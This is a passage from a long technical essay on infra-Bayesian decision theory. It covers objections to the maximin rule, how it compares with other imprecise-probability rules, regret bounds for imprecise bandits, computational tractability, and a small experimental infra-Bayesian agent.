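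This is a good reply to the charge that the theory merely restates updateless decision theory, but it has limits. The theory can handle an Omega that fills the box if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires the agent to one-box forever, because then a change of policy in the distant future would affect what happens now. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* also calls its own analysis of these problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. An agent that meets Omega only once has no chance to learn it. If its credal set just leaves open whether the box is full, it will take both boxes and leave with $1,000.

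## Is the worst case the right guide, and who chooses the set?

An agent that takes both of Omega's boxes because its credal set doesn't determine Omega's prediction is applying the maximin rule correctly. If the result is bad, the problem is the rule or the set, and critics have objected to both.

### The meteor

The most obvious objection to maximin is that it is absurdly pessimistic. You could have a stroke in the next few seconds, and an agent that always prepared for the worst would spend nearly all its effort guarding against such things. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one, so its pessimism is limited to what it can't learn. For example, one hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly.

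A reader of the introductory post described an agent that is learning which of several slot machines pays best, while a meteor might come through the ceiling. The reader wanted the agent to ignore the meteor. Diffractor answered that it will if it gives 95% of the weight to the game carrying on as normal and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen. If every action has the same worst case under the second hypothesis, that hypothesis doesn't affect which action is best. A meteor that made everything wonderful forever, whatever the agent did, wouldn't affect the choice either, for the same reason.

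The reader objected that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, keep their value when a meteor is coming. Suppose goodbyes are worth 0.1 with or without a meteor, while playing the best machine is worth 0.6 normally and 0 if the meteor hits. If the agent puts both possibilities into one set without weights, playing is worth 0, so the agent chooses goodbyes. With the weights above, playing is worth 0.57 and goodbyes are still worth 0.1. Diffractor accepted the objection for the unweighted set. With weights, the possibility of a meteor changes what the agent does only where the change loses almost no value, as when it calls its parents.

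So the same doubt about a meteor can dominate the agent's behaviour or barely affect it, depending on whether it goes into the set or into the weights. In *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, a commenter called Kaarel replies to Anthony DiGiovanni, a defender of imprecise beliefs, and calls it philosophically problematic that decisions should depend so much on how we divide uncertainty between the set and its members. Kaarel also thinks that once you rely on maximin to get by with knowing less about the probabilities, every action looks catastrophic and you end up choosing the least catastrophic one.

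DiGiovanni replied that we shouldn't shape our beliefs to fit our intuitions about how much guidance they ought to give. That may be a good defence of imprecise beliefs, but it isn't a reason to act on them by maximin, and DiGiovanni was defending maximality, a more permissive rule. Diffractor's answer is more useful, because a catastrophe that is the same for every action cancels out. That answer doesn't help if the catastrophes differ between actions and the hypothesis that allows them has a lot of weight.

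### Drawers and tennis players

Nate Soares argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that maximin doesn't even make an agent cautious. In his example, you face one of two boxes without knowing which, and you have to open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,300 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,500 |
| Drawer B | Win $2 | Win $10 |

Drawer A is worth $3 on average in Box 1 and $5 in Box 2. Both drawers are worth less in Box 1, so a maximin agent with no probabilities for the boxes compares their values there. It opens drawer A because drawer B is worth only $2 in Box 1, and it loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred. A Bayesian would open drawer B unless they were more than 5/6 sure of facing Box 1. Soares argues that maximin is too defensive about one kind of uncertainty and gambles on the rest exactly as a Bayesian would.

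Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities and doesn't require a new decision rule. Most people would rather have $100 for certain than a bet that pays $101 unless a thousand-sided die lands on one particular number, in which case they lose $898. The bet is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but losing $898 hurts more than an extra dollar helps, and the utilities can include that hurt.

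This seems right about caution, but caution was never the main reason for using maximin in infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian agent also cares about utility rather than dollars, and would open drawer B if losing $1,000 were bad enough. Kosoy uses the worst case because it yields guarantees. If the true environment satisfies one of the hypotheses in a learnable class, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least about as much utility as that hypothesis guarantees. Assuming the best case gives no such minimum.

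Soares also complains that a maximin agent has to play defensively forever, however favorable its environment has been, and asks it, "Why ain't you rich?" An agent with one fixed set has no good answer, but one with weighted hypotheses can learn from repeated games that, for instance, Box 2 turns up at least one time in five. In the worst case, drawer B is then worth $3.60 and drawer A $3.40, so the agent switches to B.

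Soares's last example depends on whether the agent can randomize. Anabel has played a tennis match, and a trusted friend gives you a logical formula that is true if she won and false if she lost. The formula is too complicated for you to evaluate immediately, so you know that your credence in her victory should be 0 or 1, but not which. Soares points out that a maximin agent would refuse to bet on the player of its choice at billion-to-one odds. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose the player, it wins a billion with probability 1/2 and loses 1 with probability 1/2, whoever won the match, so it should take the bet.

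The agent has to believe that the coin protects it. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, treats this belief as one we can infer from an agent's choices.

### Belief or aversion to risk?

An infradistribution corresponds to a concave function on payoffs, and concave functions are also the usual way to represent risk aversion. Another reader therefore wondered whether infra-Bayesianism describes what an agent believes or only how much it dislikes risk. Suppose the even bits of a stream come from a fair coin and the odd bits come from another agent, which you suspect chooses 1 slightly more often than 0. If you are risk-averse, you might bet a small amount that the next odd bit is 1, but if you have no probabilities for the odd bits, you won't bet on them at all. It isn't obvious that one function can represent both attitudes.

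Kosoy replied that an agent with an ordinary credal set, whose utility is linear in money, should always bet either everything or nothing on a single bet. More general infradistributions can recommend something in between. Take an agent that values any payoff at

min(3 × payoff if the bit is 0, payoff if the bit is 1).

The agent has 50 cents and can bet on 1 at even odds. If it stakes s dollars, its position is worth min(3(0.5 − s), 0.5 + s), which is highest at s = 0.25. So it bets half its money, as a risk-averse person might.

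The reader then asked whether any facts determine such a function, or whether we just pick one to rationalize the behaviour. Kosoy treats a credal set as a claim about the world, namely that the true distribution is in the set. If the claim is true, the agent has a guaranteed minimum, and if it is false, there is no guarantee. Under a general infradistribution, the minimum varies with the true distribution, so Kosoy sees the infradistribution as a fuzzy claim. Diffractor responded to the example by adding a hypothesis under which the odd bits are partly predictable. The agent would then bet on them occasionally, and stop if it kept losing.

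These answers work for an agent that starts out with credal sets. They are less convincing after an update, because the agent's beliefs then depend on prizes it can no longer win. Its beliefs and aims really are mixed at that point, and it must accept this to stay dynamically consistent.

### When things are already very bad

A different objection grants that unknown influences usually do harm, but holds that Murphy is a poor model of them when things are already bad enough. One reader took Murphy to stand for entropy, which tends to ruin whatever we have built. But some situations are worse than ruin. A minefield left over from a war, for example, is worse than an empty wasteland. In a hellish enough world, random disruption would tend to improve things.

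The same reader mentioned someone who scores below 20% on a quiz with five options per question, which is worse than chance. Maximin handles this case well. If an agent knows nothing about the answers, any fixed set of guesses could be entirely wrong, but random guessing gets one question in five right on average, whatever the answers are. A maximin agent therefore guesses at random.

The worst-case rule does worse in the minefield. Suppose leaving things alone is worth 0.05 for certain, while shaking them up is worth either 0.3 on average or nothing. A worst-case agent with no probabilities for these two possibilities leaves things alone, because 0.05 is the best guaranteed minimum available. Murphy is only a device for computing that minimum, and a slightly better minimum is a weak reason to stay in a minefield. An agent with weighted hypotheses would shake things up if it gave more than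 1/6 of the weight to the 0.3 hypothesis.

### Rival rules

Maximin is one of several rules for choosing with a set of probabilities. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, has a problem we can use to compare the main ones. An event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. Option a pays 13 if it happens, and option b pays 7 if it doesn't. The last two rows of the table add mixtures.

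| | Expected payoff at 0.3 | Expected payoff at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| b | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| a with probability 0.35, otherwise b | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Fair coin between a and b | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Maximin prefers b to a, and prefers the 0.35 mixture to everything else.

Minimax regret compares options by how far each could fall short of the best alternative. Option a falls short by 1 if the probability is 0.3, and b falls short by 1 if it is 0.4, so the two are tied. The fair coin falls short by only 0.5 in either case, and every other mixture falls short by more in one of them. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, measure regret this way and prove that no alternative beats the chosen option under every distribution in the set.

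The Hurwicz rule scores an option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected payoffs. An agent using this rule has a strict reason to randomize here only if the worst case has more than half the weight, in which case the 0.35 mixture is again the unique best choice. If the worst case has less than half, the best choice is a. At exactly half, every option and mixture scores 4.55.

E-admissibility, Levi's rule, permits any option that is best under some distribution in the set. Maximality is Walley's unanimity rule. Here both permit a, b and every mixture of them. If a mixture is best under some distribution, then by linearity each of its parts is just as good under it, so E-admissibility never favours a mixture over all of its parts. The same is true of maximality if the set is convex and the agent can use any mixture, because the two rules then permit the same options.

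| Rule | Choice without a coin | Choice with any random device |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | b | a with probability 0.35 |
| Minimax regret | a or b | a with probability 0.5 |
| Hurwicz, worst case over half | b | a with probability 0.35 |
| Hurwicz, worst case under half | a | a |
| E-admissibility | a or b | anything |
| Maximality | a or b | anything |

A strict preference for mixing is therefore not peculiar to maximin, but the rules that share it can disagree about the probabilities.

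Randomizing also removes a standard objection to maximin, which is that it can pick an option that isn't best under any distribution in the agent's set. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers six options and a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximin picks an option that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. For every probability in the range, some other option has a higher expected payoff, so the choice isn't E-admissible. One of the other options pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. An agent that picks the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8 expects 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which beats 2.35. In general, if an agent can use any mixture and its set is convex, the minimax theorem implies that its maximin choice is best under some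 distribution in the set.

Kosoy has also shown that an agent can imitate the Hurwicz rule by using maximin with a narrower set. Suppose the worst case has a weight of 0.4 and there is no coin, so the Hurwicz agent picks a. If we move every probability in the original range 60% of the way towards 0.4, the most favourable probability for a, the new range runs from 0.36 to 0.4. Over this range a is worth at least 4.68 and b at least 4.2, so maximin also picks a. If the worst case had no weight, the range would shrink to a single probability and the agent would be an ordinary Bayesian.

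However, the narrower set depends on the payoffs. Kosoy argues that this dependence does little harm to a prior that favours simple hypotheses, provided the utility function is also simple and the worst case has reasonable weight. The argument is meant only to show why someone who accepts the Hurwicz rule can use maximin, not to defend the rule.

### Would a maximin agent choose maximin?

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) tests whether decision theories undermine themselves. A theory does so if, when you must choose a strategy before knowing which decision you will face, it rejects the strategy of following its own advice. Maximin undermines itself in this way. The abstract's claim that popular rules for imprecise probabilities "never straightforwardly undermine themselves" holds in the paper only for E-admissibility and maximality.

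The example is a version of Ellsberg's urn with a bonus of 1 added to the less popular bets.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1: bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem 1: bet on black, with bonus | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Problem 2: bet on red or yellow, with bonus | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Problem 2: bet on black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that uses maximin and faces either problem alone turns down the bonus, betting on red in the first problem and on black or yellow in the second. If each problem is equally likely to come up, turning down the bonus in both has an expected payoff of 5 whichever ball is drawn, while taking it in both has an expected payoff of 6. So an agent that uses maximin to choose one strategy covering both problems takes the bonus.

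Infra-Bayesianism has an answer, because an infra-Bayesian agent chooses a whole policy in advance. If it knows that either problem may come up, it plans to take the bonus in both. When it learns that it faces the first problem, the offset records what it would have won in the second, so it keeps to the plan. Infra-Bayesians already accept this change in how agents update. Pettigrew and colleagues mention a similar change as a way out for theories of risk, and call it "a significant bullet to bite".

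The answer has another drawback. Suppose an agent has exact probabilities for the decisions it might face, and almost never expects to face a tie. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that any strategy maximin then accepts is, with probability 1, one that a Bayesian with some distribution from the set could follow. Bade's result about agents that can toss coins was much the same, except that here uncertainty about which decision the agent will face replaces the coin. So an infra-Bayesian agent that plans for a wide enough range of decisions would stop showing Ellsberg's preferences. The theorem doesn't apply if the agent has no probabilities for the decisions it might face.

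The paper also warns that, over a broad range of possible decisions, E-admissibility and maximality usually reject the strategy of picking at random among the permitted options. Both rules favour picking one distribution from the set and sticking to it, so an agent who follows either one looks rather like a Bayesian.

### What an agent can learn

Kosoy's own argument for maximin starts from learning. Suppose a rule gives each policy a score that depends continuously on the credal set over outcomes under that policy. A class of hypotheses is learnable under the rule if, for every hypothesis in the class, a patient enough agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true can score almost as well as if it did.

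Some classes aren't learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of two environments in which the first move leads to heaven or hell forever. The move that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, so no policy does well in both. Kosoy therefore considers hypotheses with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. That class is learnable under both maximin and the Hurwicz rule, and seems to be under any rule that never lowers a policy's score when its credal set grows. But rules of that last kind in effect assume that nature cooperates, and Kosoy doesn't find them interesting.

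Kosoy names two kinds of rule that fail in general. One adds up the worst cases for two different rewards. The other adds a worst case to a score of the cooperative kind. (The Hurwicz rule has this second form but is an exception.)

A simple example shows how the first kind fails. Suppose an agent scores policies by their worst-case amount of food plus their worst-case amount of water. Machine B gives 0.3 of each every day, for a score of 0.6. There are three hypotheses about machine A:

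- It gives 1 unit of food every day, for a score of 1.
- It gives 1 unit of water every day, for a score of 1.
- It gives 1 unit of either, with no telling which, for a score of 0, because the worst case for food and the worst case for water are both 0.

No policy does well under all three hypotheses. An agent that gets food from A every day can't distinguish the first hypothesis from the third, and to do well under the first, it has to keep using A. Likewise, an agent that always gets water from A has to keep using it to do well under the second. But under the third hypothesis, an agent that follows this policy might get almost no food or almost no water, so it would score close to 0 when it could have scored 0.6 with machine B.

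Kosoy stated these results in a short forum comment without proofs, and left open whether any other continuous rule makes the class learnable, so the comment doesn't establish that most other rules fail. If no other continuous rule does, maximin would have a new kind of justification, since the classical axioms for decision theory don't involve learning. If some do, they might lead to useful generalizations of infra-Bayesianism. Either way, the argument doesn't favour maximin over the Hurwicz rule. It also doesn't cover minimax regret, which scores a policy by comparing it with other policies, or E-admissibility and maximality, which don't give scores.

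### Who chooses the set?

Even if maximin is the right rule, it can recommend the wrong choice if the set is wrong. Suppose a bet costs 0.35 and pays 1 if some event happens. If the agent's probabilities for the event run from 0.3 to 0.7, the bet has an expected loss of 0.05 in the worst case, and the agent refuses it. If they run from 0.4 to 0.7, the bet has an expected gain of at least 0.05, and the agent accepts. Maximin doesn't determine which of these intervals is right.

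People are rarely sure of such endpoints. *A note against the maximality rule* discusses someone who might find the intervals from 0.45 to 0.65 and from 0.42 to 0.66 equally acceptable. At a price of 0.43, a maximin agent would accept the bet if it used the first interval and refuse it if it used the second.

Infra-Bayesians introduced sets to deal with non-realizability. DiGiovanni doubts that non-realizability tells us when our own credences should be imprecise, and this doubt seems justified for individual decisions. The world is too complex for us to model no matter what we are betting on, so non-realizability alone can't explain why we should have a sharp probability for a coin and a wide interval for an election, let alone why the interval should start at 0.3 rather than 0.4.

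Infra-Bayesians reply that nobody has to choose the interval directly. The agent starts with a prior over partial hypotheses that gives more weight to simpler ones, and the interval follows from the weights. Suppose one hypothesis gives the event a probability of 1/2 and has weight w, and the only other hypothesis allows any probability at all. The event then has a lower probability of w/2 and an upper probability of 1 − w/2. If w is 0.6, the interval is from 0.3 to 0.7. The weight w changes with experience, and the agent will pay 0.35 for the bet if w is above 0.7.

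This answers the question, but we must still choose the language in which to describe the hypotheses. A typical simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description. Suppose that, after some experience, the first hypothesis has four times the weight of the second. The bet is then worth 0.4, and the agent accepts it. In a language that needs one more bit to describe the first hypothesis, that hypothesis would have only twice the weight of the second, so the bet would be worth 0.33 and the agent would refuse it.

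A Bayesian has the same problem. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner can treat all environments as equally likely, or even treat all of them as possible. A Bayesian therefore has to favour some hypotheses too, and a simplicity prior over complete hypotheses depends on the choice of language in the same way. The Bayesian's decision about the bet also changes just as abruptly, when the probability of the event passes 0.35.

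Kosoy nevertheless thinks the infra-Bayesian is in a better position than the Bayesian. Bayesians often justify a simplicity prior by saying that we live in a simple universe. The best-known simplicity prior, Solomonoff's, covers every computable hypothesis, but no computer can use it exactly, so a simple universe can't contain an agent that does. An agent with limited computing power would also have to assume that the universe is easy to compute, which is the dogmatic belief that Kosoy criticized on AXRP. An infra-Bayesian agent needs to assume only that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties that it can exploit. Kosoy also hopes to show that a natural principle singles out an infra-Bayesian counterpart of Solomonoff's prior.

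The weaker assumption helps an agent that has time to learn. With enough experience, a Bayesian's choice of prior stops mattering much if one of the complete hypotheses is true, while an infra-Bayesian only needs one of the useful partial hypotheses to be true. For an agent that has to decide once, with little evidence, the prior still matters under either approach, and the initial weights can determine whether it randomizes at all. In matching pennies, suppose the agent gives weight w to the hypothesis that its opponent shows heads 60% of the time, and the rest to a hypothesis that allows anything. Showing heads has a worst-case value of 0.6w and tossing a fair coin has a value of 0.5, so the agent tosses the coin unless w is above 5/6.

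## What has been proved and built

An agent that faces the same kind of decision many times can learn which of its hypotheses to rely on, so a poor prior does less harm. Since 2024, Vanessa Kosoy and two coauthors have proved limits on how much such an agent loses while it learns. Another group has built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian agents.

### Regret when a hypothesis is only partial

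Learning theorists often study these questions with bandit problems. In each round, an agent picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the outcome. Its regret is how far its total reward falls short of a benchmark. If every arm has a fixed average payoff, the natural benchmark is the expected total from always picking the best arm.

A credal set doesn't determine an average payoff, so infra-Bayesians use a different benchmark, the most that an agent could guarantee if it knew which hypothesis was true. Suppose the true hypothesis h gives each arm x a credal set h(x). The benchmark for one round is

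V = max over x of min over P in h(x) of E_P[reward],

and the regret over N rounds is NV minus the agent's expected total reward.

For example, suppose the true hypothesis is that machine A's average payout is always between 0.7 and 1, and machine B's is always between 0.6 and 1. V is then 0.7. An agent that always plays A has no regret, even if A pays 0.7 and B pays 0.95. If A pays 0.8, the agent's regret is negative.

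The usual standard for bandits with an adversary is stricter, since it compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight. But no agent can meet that standard in some multi-step problems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of them in which regret in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees. The guarantee for haggling agents has the same form. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays HiLo with a partner who goes left 90% of the time. A hypothesis that leaves the partner's choices completely open is true and guarantees 2/3 per round. A hypothesis that includes the 90% figure is also true and guarantees 1.8. An agent with both hypotheses has to average about 1.8 in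 the long run, but an agent with only the first can settle for 2/3 and have no regret. Low regret therefore doesn't ensure that two players reach the better equilibrium, because they also need suitable hypotheses about each other.

### Learning which credal sets are right

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves regret bounds for agents that start without knowing the credal sets. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are unknown constants, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The city can learn the constants, but has to assume that Murphy chooses the split. In the worst case, everyone drives to whichever place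 has the longer waits, so the city gets the best guarantee by making the waits on the two routes equal.

Ordinary bandit methods don't fit this problem because the traffic isn't a series of independent draws from fixed distributions, the city has infinitely many settings to choose from, and drivers may suddenly change their habits when a red light gets too long. Kosoy requires only that the credal set depend on the arm in a regular way, so the reward itself can change abruptly within the set.

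Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), starts with all the hypotheses and repeats the following steps.

1. Among the remaining hypotheses, find the one that guarantees the most, and the arm that achieves this guarantee.
2. Play that arm repeatedly and average the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to narrow down the hypotheses substantially.
3. Discard the hypotheses that don't fit the average. The margin for error shrinks as 1/√τ, where τ is the number of times the agent played the arm.

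Even if the hypothesis in step 1 is false, the agent earns about as much as that hypothesis guarantees, as long as the average outcome fits it. The guarantee is at least V if the true hypothesis is still on the list. If the average outcome doesn't fit, the agent can discard at least one hypothesis. This resembles haggling, except that IUCB uses averages, so a single unexpected outcome doesn't refute any hypothesis.

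The theorem requires each hypothesis to consist of linear equations about the average outcome, such as "beach trips and cinema trips together average 0.8". Ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected regret then grows no faster than

(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D_Z | Dimension of the space of hypotheses |
| D_W | Number of independent equations in each hypothesis |
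| S | How squarely the equations cut across the range of possible outcomes, from 0 to 1 |
| R | How unevenly the equations respond to changes in the hypothesis, much like a condition number |
| C | Difference between the highest and lowest reward |

The average regret per round therefore shrinks as 1/√N, and the number of arms doesn't matter.

To see what S measures, suppose every possible outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, and under some hypothesis the average outcome lies on a certain line. S is 1 if the line passes through the centre and about 0.14 if it passes 0.99 from the centre. In the second case, moving the line outward by 0.01 would shrink the set of possible averages from a short segment to a single point, so a small error in the line's position can cause a large error in that set. Many practical problems don't have this sensitivity. For example, S is 1 in Kosoy's problem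 of a doctor who adjusts a patient's doses every month. The probabilities of two symptoms follow known formulas with a few unknown constants, while a third symptom is unpredictable.

The guarantee can still be uninformative for a very long time. Nearly the simplest case has two possible outcomes, one unknown number in the hypotheses and rewards between −1 and 1. In that case, Kosoy's explicit formula for finitely many outcomes bounds the regret after a million rounds at about 19 million, although no agent's regret could exceed 2 million. The bound falls to 0.1 per round only after roughly a hundred billion rounds. The algorithm may do far better than the proof guarantees, but Kosoy doesn't report any experiments.

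Regret grows only logarithmically with N if there is a positive "gap". Roughly, this means that whenever an optimistic but false hypothesis leads the agent to a bad arm, that arm's outcomes differ from what the hypothesis allows by at least a fixed amount.

Kosoy also proved that some of these dependencies are unavoidable. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, so no algorithm can in general beat √N or avoid a factor of D_Z. Any bound that grows as √N must also grow at least nearly as fast as 1/√S as S shrinks, and at least as fast as the cube root of R as R grows. It is unknown whether D_W has to appear.

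The restriction to equations matters too. In one family of problems, the hypotheses are close to inequalities, which place the average outcome on one side of a boundary. With D dimensions, regret can grow as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.8 when D is 11. This is a drawback because partial knowledge often takes the form of "at least" or "at most".

To fit matching pennies into this framework, we have to treat each possible bias of the agent's coin as an arm, because Kosoy's adversary sees the arm before responding. V is then 1/2, as in the one-shot game, and the agent can learn to earn about that much even if it doesn't know the payoffs at first. For games with finitely many actions, older methods already guaranteed regret proportional to √N. Kosoy adds the logarithmic bound, which applies when the possible payoff tables differ enough. But that bound includes the number of action pairs raised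 to the power 17/3, which is about 2,600 when each player has two actions.

### A more general bound

Appel and Kosoy extended this theory to multi-step decisions by treating a whole policy as one arm and everything that happens under it as one outcome. They built on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. This coefficient measures how much regret an agent has to risk from hypotheses it can't yet distinguish from its current prediction.

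With credal sets, a hypothesis is hard to distinguish from a prediction that falls inside or near the hypothesis's set. The relation works in only one direction, since a 0.5 forecast of rain allows only one of the probabilities allowed by "rain has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8".

Let d(ε) be the infra-Bayesian version of the coefficient, where ε is how far a hypothesis can be from the prediction and still count as close. The main theorem limits the regret over T rounds to

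2T × d(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total inaccuracy of the agent's predictions, α limits their total overestimate of its rewards, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. If d(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε and β grows only logarithmically, the first term grows roughly as √T.

A Bayesian wouldn't need α, because accurate predictions of ordinary probabilities can't overestimate rewards by much. An agent that uses credal sets can predict accurately and still overestimate them substantially. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, the arm actually gives 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction fits the hypothesis perfectly but is 0.1 too high.

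Appel and Kosoy therefore produce predictions with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's prediction falls outside that hypothesis's set, and another bettor profits when the prediction is too optimistic. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can hold more than that total, so none can keep profiting, and the predictions can't go on being wrong or overoptimistic for long. With finitely many hypotheses, β is at most the logarithm of twice their number divided by δ.

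The theory also shows which problems agents can learn at all. If d(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the prediction errors grow more slowly than T, then regret grows more slowly than T raised to some power below 1. If d(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate. The upper and lower bounds on regret can be far apart. When d(ε) shrinks as √ε, for example, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as √T, even if we ignore prediction errors.

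For linear problems like the traffic lights, but with finitely many arms and outcomes, the theorem replaces D_Z² with D_Z. This matches the best possible dependence on dimension for ordinary linear bandits.

### Which of these agents could a computer run?

Neither IUCB nor the algorithm behind the 2025 bounds is guaranteed to run in a reasonable time. With only a few arms, this doesn't matter, because the standard algorithm Exp3 already works. Exp3 picks arms at random, favours those that have given high rewards, and does nearly as well as the best single arm in hindsight. The best arm under the true hypothesis has an expected reward of at least V in every round, so Exp3 has low regret by the infra-Bayesian standard too.

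*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case with infinitely many arms. The arms and outcomes are points in Euclidean balls, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome y of arm x by an equation of the form Cy + Bx + d = 0.

Their agent keeps a record of which combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen. It scores an arm by the lowest value, over all outcomes, of

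reward + λ × unfamiliarity,

and plays the arm with the highest score. A bad outcome counts for less if it is unlike anything the agent has seen, so the agent is optimistic about unfamiliar arms. It stays with an arm until the average outcome is clearly unfamiliar, then updates its record and chooses again. This happens only about log T times. Each of these periods costs up to about λ in regret, and each round costs about another 1/λ, so choosing λ = √T keeps the total near √T.

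Kosoy and Pathak's simpler version, which plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds, has regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for the improved version. The AI model GPT 6 Astra found the improvement, working from their notes.

Small changes to this special case make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. A simplex is a natural way to describe most everyday uncertainty, but with it, even an agent that already knew the true hypothesis would find it hard to compute the best arm. In another example, learning is hard even though the best arm is easy to find once the hypothesis is known.

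| Problem | Regret grows as | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Few arms | √T | Exp3 |
| Linear equations, arms and outcomes from balls | √T | Kosoy and Pathak's |
| Linear equations, outcomes from a simplex | √T | None unless NP-hard problems are easy |

These are statements about how computing time grows with the size of the problem. They don't rule out solving small cases exactly.

### A small working agent

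Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first proof of concept for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. It handles decisions with finitely many outcomes, and each round starts afresh. The agent computes the lower expectation of each policy on a list of candidates, including randomized ones, and samples an action from the best policy. It then applies the infra-Bayesian update. As a check, the researchers gave it a single a-measure with the same prior as a Bayesian agent. The two agents got exactly the same results on four two-armed bandit problems.

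The researchers then gave the agent two arms with interval uncertainty. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change in any way within these ranges from round to round. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees at least 0.4 on average. Tossing a coin to choose an arm wouldn't help, because both arms can be at their lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, at the same time.

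At worst, the infra-Bayesian agent falls short of the better arm by 0.3 per round, which happens if arm 1 is really at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4. A Bayesian who pulls arm 1 can fall short by 0.5. But the Bayesians in this comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2, because it would expect 0.6 from arm 2 and 0.5 from arm 1. It would therefore do as well here as the infra-Bayesian agent.

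The agent also learns nothing in this problem. If arm 1 gave higher rewards for a thousand rounds, the agent would still pull arm 2, since the rewards might change in the next round. The total reward it misses by not pulling the better arm can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds, although its regret against the guaranteed value of 0.4 is never positive.

The "trap bandit" does involve learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table always pick the arm with the highest expected payoff.

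| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for the actual world. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. Each pull of that arm then loses 9.6 on average compared with pulling the other arm.

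In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and the same as one with the right prior. But the Bayesian's prior doesn't have to be very accurate. Once the Bayesian knows which arm has the higher reward, pulling that arm gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so it will also avoid the arm if it gives risky worlds a probability above 4%. Thompson sampling, which acts on hypotheses drawn at random, barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

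In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. The Bayesian agent took a risk by pulling the better arm, but its expected regret in a risky world is at most 960, and such a world occurs in only one run in a hundred. Risky worlds therefore add less than 10 to its average regret, so it still does better on average than the infra-Bayesian agent. An infra-Bayesian agent could match it by putting weights on the two kinds of world, but it would then need the same information as the Bayesian.

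### The predictor tests

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p. The predictor knows p, and if its accuracy is a, it predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2a − 1) + (1 − a).

The agent expects 10 times this from the opaque box, plus 1 − p from the transparent one. The total is

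11 − 10a + p(20a − 11),

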